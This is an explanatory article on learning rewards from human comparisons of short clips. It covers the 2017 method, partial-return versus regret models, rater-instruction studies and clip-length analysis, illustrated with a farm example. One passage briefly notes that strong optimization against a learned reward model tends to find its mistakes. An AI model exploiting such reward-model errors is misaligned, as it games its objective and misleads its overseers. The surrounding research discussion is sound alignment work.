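# Judging long-term behavior from comparisons of short clips

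## How a reward is learned from comparisons of short clips

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI agent when nobody can write a formula for what the agent should achieve. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior and choose the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains to score well by those predictions. The method became prominent in 2017 with simulated robots and video games, and developers of language models later adopted it. Its first raters judged one or two seconds of behavior at a time. A patient's health or the state of a field may take months or years to respond to an agent's actions, so it matters how far judgments of such short clips can guide an agent whose actions have long-term effects.

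### The vocabulary, on a farm

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. For example, an AI system might manage a farm for many years. The system is the agent, and the farm, with its soil, weather and markets, is the environment. Time is divided into steps, which in this example are days. Each day the agent receives an observation (camera images, soil readings, the bank balance) and takes an action, such as ordering seed or sending out a tractor. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. The full sequence of observations and actions, from the first day to the last, is a trajectory.

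OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching text on the key concepts of the field, defines the reward as a number that tells the agent how good or bad the current state of the world is, and the return as the sum of rewards over a trajectory. If the farm's reward is each day's profit in thousands of dollars, the return is the total profit. Designers often make later rewards count for less, by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

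$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 per day, income two years away counts at 0.999^730, or about 48%, of its face value. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter, and here it is 1,000 days.

Every autumn the agent can spread manure and sow a cover crop, a planting that protects the soil over winter. Suppose this costs 3,000 dollars. Skipping it costs nothing and leaves a clean, bare field that looks well kept, but two years later the poorer soil brings in 20,000 dollars less at harvest. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. The advantage of an action is the difference between the expected return after that action and the value of the state:

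$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here V is the value, and Q is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy π. If the policy is always to sow, skipping the cover crop once has an advantage of 3 − 0.48 × 20, or about −6.6. This includes both today's saving of 3 and the loss in two years, but someone who watched the farm for a week would see only the saving.

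The dollar figures are invented, but the effects of neglecting soil do take a while to show. *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates* compares winter wheat at commercial sites in England, in the first year after a change of fertilizer rate, with wheat in the long-running Broadbalk experiment, where each plot gets the same rate every year. Without nitrogen fertilizer, the commercial sites yielded 5.0 metric tons per hectare, against 1.7 at Broadbalk, partly because the crop was still using residues of earlier fertilizer. *Why organic resources and current fertilizer formulations in Southern Africa cannot sustain maize productivity* describes a field experiment in Zimbabwe in which yields fell from between 5.0 and 8.0 tons in the first year to between 0.1 and 6.0 in the ninth. The soil's high initial fertility had kept the early yields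 up. Yields also fell on plots that received manure and other organic matter, so the experiment is better evidence of the delay than of the effects of neglect.

### The training loop of 2017

Profit is easy to write down as a reward, but a farm's owner wants more than profit, and for many tasks no such number exists. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore replaced the environment's reward with a human rater who compared short clips. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the 2017 work with the first use of a deep neural network for the learned reward, and point out that short clips demand less of the rater than full trajectories do. Christiano and colleagues gathered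 about a hundred times as many comparisons as the closest earlier work, with less than ten times the human hours. Long trajectories are still hard to compare. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, give the example of autonomous driving, where a person can hardly compare two drives that each last for hours.

The loop begins with the agent following its policy, a neural network that is random at first. This produces trajectories, which are like the record of the farm agent's days.

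Software then cuts clips from these trajectories and chooses which pairs to show the rater. It draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as the rater will see and evaluates each with three reward models, which are networks that score moments of behavior. Each model has trained on a slightly different sample of the answers so far. The rater sees the pairs on which the models disagree most, on the theory that answers to those pairs will improve the models most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

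The rater watches both clips and chooses the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". Pairs marked "can't tell" are left out of the data. The written instructions were to choose the clip in which better things happen and to consider only events the raters "actually witness in the clip". For the Atari video games, raters were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. If a clip began after the player's death, without showing the death, raters were to treat it as average play.

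Next comes the fitting of the reward model. Write r̂(o, a) for the score it gives to observation o and action a. The probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B depends on the two sums of scores:

$$\hat{P}[A \succ B] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^A, a_t^A)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^A, a_t^A)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^B, a_t^B)\right)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates hidden strengths from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on the same principle, predicting how often one player beats another from the gap between their ratings. The sum inside each exponential is the clip's partial return, which counts only the reward within the clip. Christiano and colleagues did not discount inside the clip, which assumes that raters do not care when in the clip a good thing happens.

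Training adjusts the reward model so as to minimize the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the answers raters actually gave:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \left( \mu(A)\log \hat{P}[A \succ B] + \mu(B)\log \hat{P}[B \succ A] \right)$$

The weight μ is 1 for the clip the rater chose and 0 for the other, or one half for each after a tie.

Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize predicted reward. All these steps run at the same time. Raters keep comparing new clips as the agent changes, because reward models fitted only to early clips did poorly.

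### One comparison, with numbers

Suppose each clip from the farm covers three autumn days. In clip A the agent does nothing to the soil, so the field stays bare and neat and there are no bills. In clip B a crew spreads manure and sows the cover crop, which leaves mud on the tracks and an invoice for seed. The current reward model gives the days in A scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, totaling 1.8, and the days in B scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, totaling 0.8. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

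If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been about 1.31. After the choice of A, the fitting step raises A's total and lowers B's, in proportion to the 27% probability the model had given to B. All three days in a clip receive the same adjustment because the formula uses only their sum. The model then assigns a slightly higher reward to bare autumn ground.

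People sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so in 2017 Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With this correction, the 73% becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71%. No answer gets a predicted probability below 5%, which limits how much a single mistake can change the model.

The comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's score raises both totals equally and changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to an average of zero before training the agent on them.

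### The scale of the first experiments

The clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. Human raters made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took them between 30 minutes and 5 hours. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert, with human raters, it never got past the first level. In a separate trial, a one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to do backflips, a behavior that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

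Raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did. In the Atari experiments, an agent trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips shown to raters contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the agent's training.

These figures are now historical. Today the comparison is usually between two written answers to the same prompt, and many teams use AI models instead of human raters to supply the preferences, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But according to Assmus and colleagues, most of the literature, including well-known work on language models, still relies on the formula's assumption that a choice reflects summed reward, over a clip or over a whole trajectory.

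### Acts and effects that never share a clip

A more speculative use of the method is to supply the reward function for a "brain-like AGI". Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, uses the term for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that could do what people and societies do, such as develop a science or build a company, using the same kinds of algorithms as the brain. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes it as a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, in a system that keeps changing its own weights as it runs. According to Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the brain has a reward function, centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem, that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to put a corresponding function in its source code. One candidate is a reward model fitted to raters'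 choices, which would score what the system does from moment to moment, much as pain and satisfaction do in an animal. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) sketches a similar idea for agents that learn from a stream of experience lasting years. A neural network computes a reward from the agent's interactions with its user and environment, and the user's feedback keeps adjusting the network. Byrnes does not think a classifier trained on human judgments would keep working as the reward function, because strong optimization against such a model tends to find its mistakes.

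The 5,500 pairs of Atari clips compared in 2017, at 1.7 seconds a clip, come to a little over 5 hours of footage, which is very little for a system that will work for years. Money could buy more footage, but even a thousand times as many clips would not solve a worse problem. A clip can show both an act and its effect only if the effect arrives before the clip ends, so when the effect takes a year, even a clip of a few days is too short. A comparison might by chance pair the autumn when the agent skipped the cover crop with the failed harvest that followed from it, but the rater would still be choosing between the two clips, and nothing on the screen would show that one led to the other.

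The method can still work, because the comparisons only have to identify bad outcomes, not their causes. Raters can show that a failed harvest is bad whenever they see one, and the reward model then gives failed harvests low scores. The reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the agent's own trajectories rather than from clips, has to discover that bare fields in autumn lead to failed harvests.

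That division of labor depends on raters marking down the poor harvest when it comes. The 2017 instructions, applied literally to the farm, would make this less likely, because they tell raters to ignore how the agent got into its situation. A rater who sees the agent working exhausted soil competently would then have no reason to object.

The size of the penalty for a failed harvest is also hard to learn from comparisons. If raters always prefer a good harvest to a failed one, a gap of 5 between the two clips predicts that choice with 94.4% probability (with the allowance for random answers) and a gap of 50 predicts it with 95.0%, so the answers hardly distinguish the two. But the size of the gap can determine whether neglect earns the agent more reward overall. If neglect gains 1.0 per clip, as in the worked comparison, over twenty clip-length stretches before one harvest fails, then without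 discounting it comes out 15 ahead with a gap of 5 and 30 behind with a gap of 50. Comparisons that involve middling harvests can narrow the range, much as chess ratings connect a grandmaster to a beginner through the players in between.

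## What a rater's choice says about the time after the clip

The formula that Christiano and colleagues fitted to raters' choices adds up the reward inside each clip and stops at the last frame. If raters judged that way, their choices would carry no information about anything later. But someone who watches three moves of a chess game can still have an opinion about who played better before anyone has won anything, because they can see where the game is heading. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed a preference model that allows for such judgments. It assumes that raters compare the regret of each clip, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones.

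### Partial return and regret

Both models feed a difference between two numbers into the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large difference into near certainty. In the partial return model, which is the 2017 formula in a shorter form, the numbers are the sums of reward in the two clips:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{A} r - \sum_{B} r\right)$$

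To define regret, write V*(s) for the value of state s under the best possible policy. This is the return an agent could still collect from s if it made no more mistakes. Suppose for now that the world is deterministic, so that an action in a given state always has the same result. A step that starts in state s_t, earns reward r_t and ends in state s_{t+1} then has a regret of

$$\text{regret}_t = V^*(s_t) - \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\right]$$

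The bracket holds the best total the agent can still reach after taking the step. If the step was the best one available, this equals V*(s_t) and the regret is zero. Any worse step has a positive regret. For a clip of three steps, the regrets add up to

$$\left[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\right] + \left[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\right] + \left[V^*(s_2) - r_2 - V^*(s_3)\right]$$

The values of the two intermediate states, s₁ and s₂, each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel. The same happens in a clip of any length n, which leaves

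$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\right)$$

The rater prefers the clip with less regret:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

The partial return is still part of this formula. The value of the end state, V*(s_n), summarizes in one number what could still happen after the last frame. Including the value of the start state, V*(s₀), avoids blaming the agent for problems that existed before the clip began. If both clips start in the same state and run until the task is over, the start values cancel, the end values are zero, and the two models make the same prediction. Their predictions can differ when a clip stops before the task is over or when the clips start in different states.

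When results depend partly on luck, the deterministic formula would count bad luck as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues therefore replace the actual result of an action with its expected result, Q*(s, a). The regret of a step becomes V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the negative of the action's advantage under the best policy. For example, a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret because the ticket was a bad bet. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the partial return model always ties preferences to outcomes, while the regret model can also account for preferences about decisions.

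### The car and the wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. They give no values for the states, so the ones below are invented.

| Clip | Start value | Reward in clip | End value | Partial return | Regret |
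|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speeds toward the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

The partial return model counts only the scrape, so it predicts that raters will prefer the speeding car with probability logistic(1), or 73%. A scrape was the best result still possible for the escaping car, so the regret model assigns it no regret and predicts that raters will prefer the escape with probability logistic(10), or above 99.99%.

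The crash happens after the clip ends, so a rater who marks the speeding car down has to notice the wall, judge the speed and work out what comes next. If the rater thinks the driver can still brake and will lose only 2, the regret falls from 10 to 2 and the probability of preferring the escape falls to 88%. If the rater does not notice the wall, the end value looks like 0, both clips have a regret of 0, and the regret model predicts a 50% chance of preferring either clip.

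### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Suppose raters compared every possible pair of clips infinitely often and always chose as one of the two models predicts. Knox and colleagues call that model identifiable if these choices are always enough to find a reward function and discount factor with the same best policies as the raters' true ones. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and the partial return model is not. In most of the cases where the partial return model fails, the choices lack information that an agent needs when its actions have late effects.

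When raters judge clips by partial return, the size of gains and losses is hard to learn from their choices, and can be impossible to learn if they never make an error. The proof uses a gamble in which an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins some amount half the time and loses 10 the other half. An error-free rater ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. These identical rankings don't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is at 11, with an average gain of 0.5, but not at 9. The missing sizes can be learned from raters' error rates if they err exactly as often as the formula predicts. Knox and colleagues consider this "an undesirable crutch", since it requires human mistakes to follow a precise mathematical pattern. An error-free rater who judges by regret makes different choices in the two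 cases, preferring both results of the gamble to the safe action when the win is worth 11, and the safe action to both when it is worth 9.

The problem also appeared in simulations, whether or not the choices contained errors. The researchers built ten small grid worlds in which an agent could earn a safe 50 or take an even chance of winning 1,000 or losing 50, and generated 3,000 comparisons for each world. The reward learned using regret led to near-optimal behavior in all ten worlds, while the reward learned using partial return did so in none.

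Penalties that build up over time cause a related failure. Suppose an agent can leave a task immediately with a penalty of 10, or take a slower route of two steps with equal penalties, and each clip shows one step. The slow route is better at 4 per step, for a total of 8, but worse at 6 per step, for a total of 12. In both cases, any single step of the slow route looks better than the immediate exit, so a rater who compares partial returns without error makes the same choices. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed clip length by making the slow route one step longer than the clip.

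Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the reward's zero point, so the partial return model can also reverse the goal when the agent's actions affect how long the task lasts. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a destination, it should hurry. If every step is worth 2 points more, the agent gains 1 point for each step it stays away, so its best policy is never to arrive. Unlike the failures with error-free raters, this one remains when raters make mistakes. It does no harm in tasks that never end or always last equally long, so it wouldn't affect a farm agent that works indefinitely.

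When each clip is a single step, partial return is just the immediate reward, so the discount factor has no effect, and patient and impatient raters would make the same choices. According to Knox and colleagues, the best-known uses of the method with language models are of this kind because they treat a whole answer as one step. A choice based on regret does depend on the discount factor. On the farm, with a daily discount factor of 0.999, the later harvest loss outweighs the price of the cover crop, so a rater who judges by regret prefers sowing. With 0.99, the same loss counts for only about 13 dollars, and the rater prefers the bare field.

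The regret model avoids all these failures because regret cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only in clips made up entirely of best actions. These clips therefore rank highest. Since the imagined record contains every possible clip, the top-ranked clips show every best action in every state, which is enough to determine the best policies. The argument holds whether or not raters make errors, as long as they choose the clip with less regret more than half the time.

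The proof is about how much information the choices contain, and it assumes that raters can rank clips by their true regret. To do this, raters must already know, at least implicitly, which actions are best. The learner can then recover all of this knowledge from their comparisons. Whether real raters have and use such knowledge is an empirical question.

### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a game in which a delivery van drives across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs 1 dollar in gas, or 2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that costs 1. After driving the van themselves, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three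 moves long. The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and of 35 more who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. Its cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). The improvement is clear but not large. A loss of 0.57 roughly corresponds to giving the actual answers a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. Answers of "same" lower both probabilities, because no model can beat guessing on them.

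A more flexible model, with an adjustable weight for each of the three terms in the deterministic regret formula, reached a loss of 0.55. With the weight on the reward inside the clip scaled to 1, the best fit gave the end state's value a weight of 0.94 and the start state's value −0.53. Regret implies weights of 1 and −1 for the two states, and partial return implies 0 for both. So these raters cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the money it made or lost on the way, but they corrected for where it started only about half as much as regret implies.

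The researchers then learned reward functions from the choices and computed the best policy for each one. They scored the policies on a scale from 0 for random driving to 1 for perfect driving. With all 1,812 comparisons, both preference models led to near-perfect driving. When the researchers split the data into smaller training sets, the regret model did so more often.

The most striking result came from the first 1,437 comparisons alone, where regret led to a score of 0.999 and partial return to −12.7, far worse than random driving. This is weak evidence about human foresight, because both clips in each of those pairs had the same number of moves before the trip ended, so the choices could not determine the zero point of the reward. The researchers had collected the remaining comparisons to help the partial return model, and when they removed only the clips that ended early, its score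 was again −12.7.

Simulated raters gave a fairer test of how well each model conveys a goal. In 100 randomly generated delivery worlds, each model learned from choices it had generated itself. After 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving in 83 worlds and the partial return model in 73. After 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

### Raters who don't know the best policy

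The regret model assumes that raters can judge how far an action falls short of the best policy for a task. Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the best policy, in which case they cannot meaningfully make that estimate. In their own model, raters only have to extrapolate the policy they are watching. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and expect the assumption to hold less well when raters have less expertise. They had designed their delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best move was usually hard to find, and regret still predicted raters' choices better. But these raters knew the rules and the price of everything on the map, and the researchers had screened out nearly two thirds of the people they recruited. The raters also only had to foresee a drive across a small grid. If they were judging how to run a farm over the next ten years,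 nobody could explain to them in the same way all the rules that would determine the outcome.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, make a different criticism of the formula. Because it measures every action by its advantage under the best policy, it treats each clip as if a perfect agent had produced it and would carry on afterward. Suppose an agent on the farm sows the cover crop in autumn but always plows it under too early to do any good. The formula would give the sowing full credit, as though a perfect farmer took over the next morning. Cho and colleagues instead define regret as the gap between the best achievable return and the return of the policy that actually made the clip. To use their definition, the learner needs a record of which policy produced each clip. They agree that regret is more informative than partial return when rewards are rare.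 In a simulated robot task where nearly all the reward came at the end, partial return was nearly the same for clips from the early and middle stages, while regret was spread more evenly over the whole task.

Knox and colleagues list further weaknesses of their regret model. It assumes that people prefer a good decision with an unlucky result to a bad decision with a lucky one, but they suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface. Fitting the model also takes a lot of computation, because V* depends on the reward function, which changes throughout the fitting. They approximated V* from 70 policies computed in advance, and their reward function had only six adjustable weights. In simulations where raters followed one model and the learner assumed the other, wrongly assuming regret gave worse results than wrongly assuming partial return, which suggests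 that regret is the riskier assumption when it is unclear how raters judge.

Interest in regret has nevertheless spread to language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that human feedback is "inherently prospective and counterfactual", meaning that raters compare an answer with better ones they can imagine. It proposes a training method based on this idea.

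### Changing how raters judge

If people can make either kind of judgment, a developer might ask them for the kind the learning algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to do this, mostly with the delivery game. Each experiment had a control group that got no special guidance.

In one experiment, raters saw the partial return or the regret of each clip, with regret labeled "opportunity cost". This is possible only when the true reward is available, so the experiment served as a proof of concept. In another, the researchers taught raters to work out one of the two quantities themselves and gave them feedback on practice pairs. In a variant, the trained raters then made their comparisons in an unfamiliar game about a spaceship. The lightest intervention changed only the question. Control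 raters answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered toward that model.

| Intervention | Partial return: control → steered | Regret: control → steered |
|---|---|---|
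| Quantity shown on screen | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Different question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Every intervention meant to make raters more short-sighted, by steering them toward partial return, had a statistically significant effect, including the reworded question. Steering raters toward regret worked when the screen showed the regret value or when they had trained on the same game. The training did not carry over to the spaceship game, and the question about decision-making made no clear difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue contributed to the spaceship result. Raters trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and rated their ability to determine the quantity they had been taught at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for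 the partial return group.

Another reason is that the control groups already leaned toward regret, which left less room for improvement. In all four experiments, regret matched more of their choices than partial return did. Raters also agreed more with regret when they were taught it. Asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned in the delivery game, those trained on regret averaged 6.3 on a seven-point scale, and those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The groups had only 9 or 10 people each, except in the experiment with numbers on the screen. The researchers again excluded many people who failed the comprehension checks, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. The evidence that instructions matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large their effect is.

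The 2017 instruction to consider only what happens in the clip is close to asking raters to judge immediate outcomes. It probably made their choices fit the partial return formula better but removed some of what they could have conveyed about the future.

Choices that fit the preference model better did not always produce a better learned reward. When raters trained on partial return judged the same game, the rewards learned from their choices did comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute mainly to the open zero point. Training raters on regret improved the learned rewards in both games, even in the spaceship game, where it had not measurably changed how well the choices fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. A learner would get more information from both than from either alone. For example, judgments of outcomes show that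 winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgments of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### The rater's forecast

In the regret formula, the future after the clip counts only through the value of the end state. The rater has to estimate that value from what the clip shows, such as the wall, the speed of the car or the bare soil. A short clip therefore gives information about the long run only through the rater's forecast, and that information is only as good as the forecast.

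In the farm example, a rater's choice can depend heavily on the later loss they expect from skipping the cover crop. Suppose two clips begin in the same field on the same autumn day, and the agent skips the cover crop in one and sows it in the other. The costs and discount factor are the same as before, and rewards are in thousands of dollars. A rater who judges by regret and knows that skipping leads to a later loss of 20,000 dollars prefers sowing with a probability of 99.9%. If the rater instead expects a loss of 5,000 dollars, they discount it to about 2,400, conclude that the cover crop isn't worth its price of 3,000, and prefer the bare field with a probability of 65%. If they expect no later loss, that probability rises to 95%, exactly as the partial return model predicts. The preference switches at an expected loss of about 6,200 dollars.

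All three raters judge by regret and want the farm to make money over the long run. They differ only in what they believe about soil. The learner receives only their choices, so it cannot tell a mistaken forecast from a different goal. If most raters expect a loss of 5,000 dollars, more comparisons will only measure the 65% more precisely. Raters who know the subject would help, within the limits of their knowledge. In the maize experiment in Zimbabwe, a rater who saw the good first harvest without knowing about the soil would probably have expected more good harvests.

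## How long a clip should be

A longer clip leaves less of the future for the rater to guess, but it takes more of the rater's time. Two years of footage from the farm would include the poor harvest, so nobody would have to predict it. In practice, researchers have mostly shown raters clips of a second or two. They chose these lengths to suit people's attention, which has little to do with how long an agent's actions continue to have effects.

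### What raters can take in

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips made each comparison more useful but each frame less useful. The rater's time matters most, though, and neither the number of comparisons nor the number of frames measures it exactly. Raters needed a while to understand even short clips, so shortening them further saved little time. Above a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range and settled on 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games.

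Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames on the robot tasks, with much worse results. They would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well as with clips, because a single frame contains less information. Human confusion cannot explain the difference, since in these tests a program gave the answers and always preferred whatever had the higher true reward. In games where points are rare, two very short clips often contain no points, so even a perfect judge has to call a tie. The researchers note that using clips kept ties from making up a large majority of their data.

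Human raters also have to work out what is happening in a clip. In Qbert, the player has to change the color of as many blocks as possible without jumping off the side or running into enemies. The agent failed to learn this game from human raters, but with the program's answers it eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. They had asked raters to play each game for five minutes beforehand, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

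Earlier researchers had avoided this problem by having people compare whole trajectories, but each comparison took more than ten times as long as in 2017. Quicker comparisons made it practical to train a deep network on the answers. But the earlier tasks were also much simpler, so we can't tell from the difference in speed which method would teach the same agent more in an hour.

The 2017 clips looked short to a viewer but were not especially short relative to the agent's effective horizon. The Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or under 7 seconds of play. A 25-step clip covered a quarter of that. For the robots, a clip covered between 8% and 30% of the effective horizon, depending on the task. On the farm, where the effective horizon is 1,000 days, a clip covering a quarter of it would last more than eight months.

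### Longer clips in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested clip length directly, using simulated raters and 30 random versions of their delivery game. The clips were 1 to 20 moves long, and the learner received 3 to 3,000 comparisons.

Longer clips clearly helped when the raters judged by partial return, which ignores everything after the clip. The improvement was large if the raters made no errors and smaller if they did. When the raters judged by regret, which already takes later consequences into account, clip length made no clear difference if they made no errors and only a slight difference if they did. With 20-move clips, error-free raters of both kinds led to similar results, probably because 20 moves are enough to cross all but the largest of these grids, so the clip shows most of what a rater would otherwise have to foresee.

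Knox and colleagues expected longer clips to have a drawback too, because it is harder to tell which moment made a long clip better. In this experiment, the benefits outweighed that drawback. But the learner got the same number of comparisons at every length, so it had 20 times as much footage with the longest clips as with the shortest. The experiment therefore supports the 2017 finding that longer clips help more per clip, but it doesn't test whether they help less per frame.

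### Clips too alike to tell apart

Raters also make mistakes when two clips are nearly equally good. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *S-EPOA* by comparing 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, judging 60 pairs at each of several gaps in true return. The smaller the gap, the less often their choices matched the true reward, even though they knew the tasks well.

A common way of choosing pairs makes such cases more frequent. The 2017 system and many later ones show raters the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. Suppose each model's estimate of a clip's return is off by a random amount. The models will still agree on which clip is better if the gap in return is large, but their errors can lead them to different rankings if it is small. Mu and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that disagreement rises as the gap shrinks, so this method tends to select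 pairs that people find hard to judge.

To fix this, they changed how pairs were chosen and kept the clip length the same. The agent first learns a range of distinct behaviors without any reward. The software then looks for pairs on which the models disagree and whose underlying behaviors differ in expected return. In a simulated walking robot's running task, a simulated rater could tell apart 46% of the pairs chosen this way, up from 24%. In a task with a four-legged robot, the share rose only from 36% to 38%.

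Longer clips might also help, although Mu and colleagues did not test this. If one runner moves at 5 meters per second and another is 5% faster, they are less than 40 centimeters apart after 1.5 seconds but 15 meters apart after a minute. Slow effects are harder to judge, because for months after the agent skips the cover crop, a two-second clip of the neglected field may look just like one of a healthy field.

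### Raters who guess the rest

Assmus and colleagues analyze the choice of clip length mathematically, as part of their algorithm SP3O. Their preference model assumes that a rater adds up the reward in the clip and then guesses what will follow. For clips of L steps,

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\left(\left[R(A) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}(A)\right] - \left[R(B) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}(B)\right]\right)$$

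Here R is the discounted reward of the first L − 1 steps. Q̂ is the rater's guess of the return from the last step onward, assuming the agent continues with the policy that produced the clip. The guess equals the true value plus an error between −ν and ν. The error need not be random, so every rater may make the same mistake.

The guess is only about the policy in the clip, so a rater doesn't need to know the ideal route to mark down a robot that is walking away from its goal. But in the farm example, the rater would still need to know what happens to soil when a farmer keeps farming this way.

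SP3O has no reward model. In each round, the agent's current policy produces a batch of trajectories, and the software cuts them into clips and pairs these at random. Raters compare each pair many times. If 73% of the answers favor clip A, the inverse of the logistic function converts this into a difference in return of about 1.0. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, in proportion to the difference. It also limits how far the policy can move in each round.

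Assmus and colleagues prove that if raters' guesses of future value are exact, comparisons of clips of any length, even a single step, move the policy in the same direction on average as comparisons of whole trajectories would. In their analysis, length matters because raters guess wrongly and can watch only a limited amount of footage.

### Two sources of error

To learn from the answers, SP3O has to estimate how well the current policy does. Call the true average score of its clips J, with each score including the discounted future, and call the estimate from a sample of clips Ĵ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ

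$$\left|\hat{J} - J\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

N is the total number of steps that raters watch in one round, counting both clips in each pair.

The first term is the sampling error. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent measurements can stray from the true average. A budget of N steps provides N/(2L) pairs, so doubling the clip length L halves the number of pairs and raises this term by about 41%. The factor in front, 1/(1 − γ), is the largest possible return.

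The second term is the forecasting error. The rater's guess begins at the last step of the clip, so discounting multiplies any error in it by γ to the power L − 1. A one-step clip leaves the whole error ν, and longer clips reduce it. N does not appear in this term because more footage cannot correct a mistake that all raters share, such as underestimating the loss from bare soil.

The best length balances the two terms. Short clips work better when there is little footage, because the sampling error is large, but clips can be longer as the amount of footage grows.

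### Tests with simulated raters

Assmus and colleagues tested this prediction on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in runs of 1,000 steps. They tried eight clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best clip length increased with the viewing budget.

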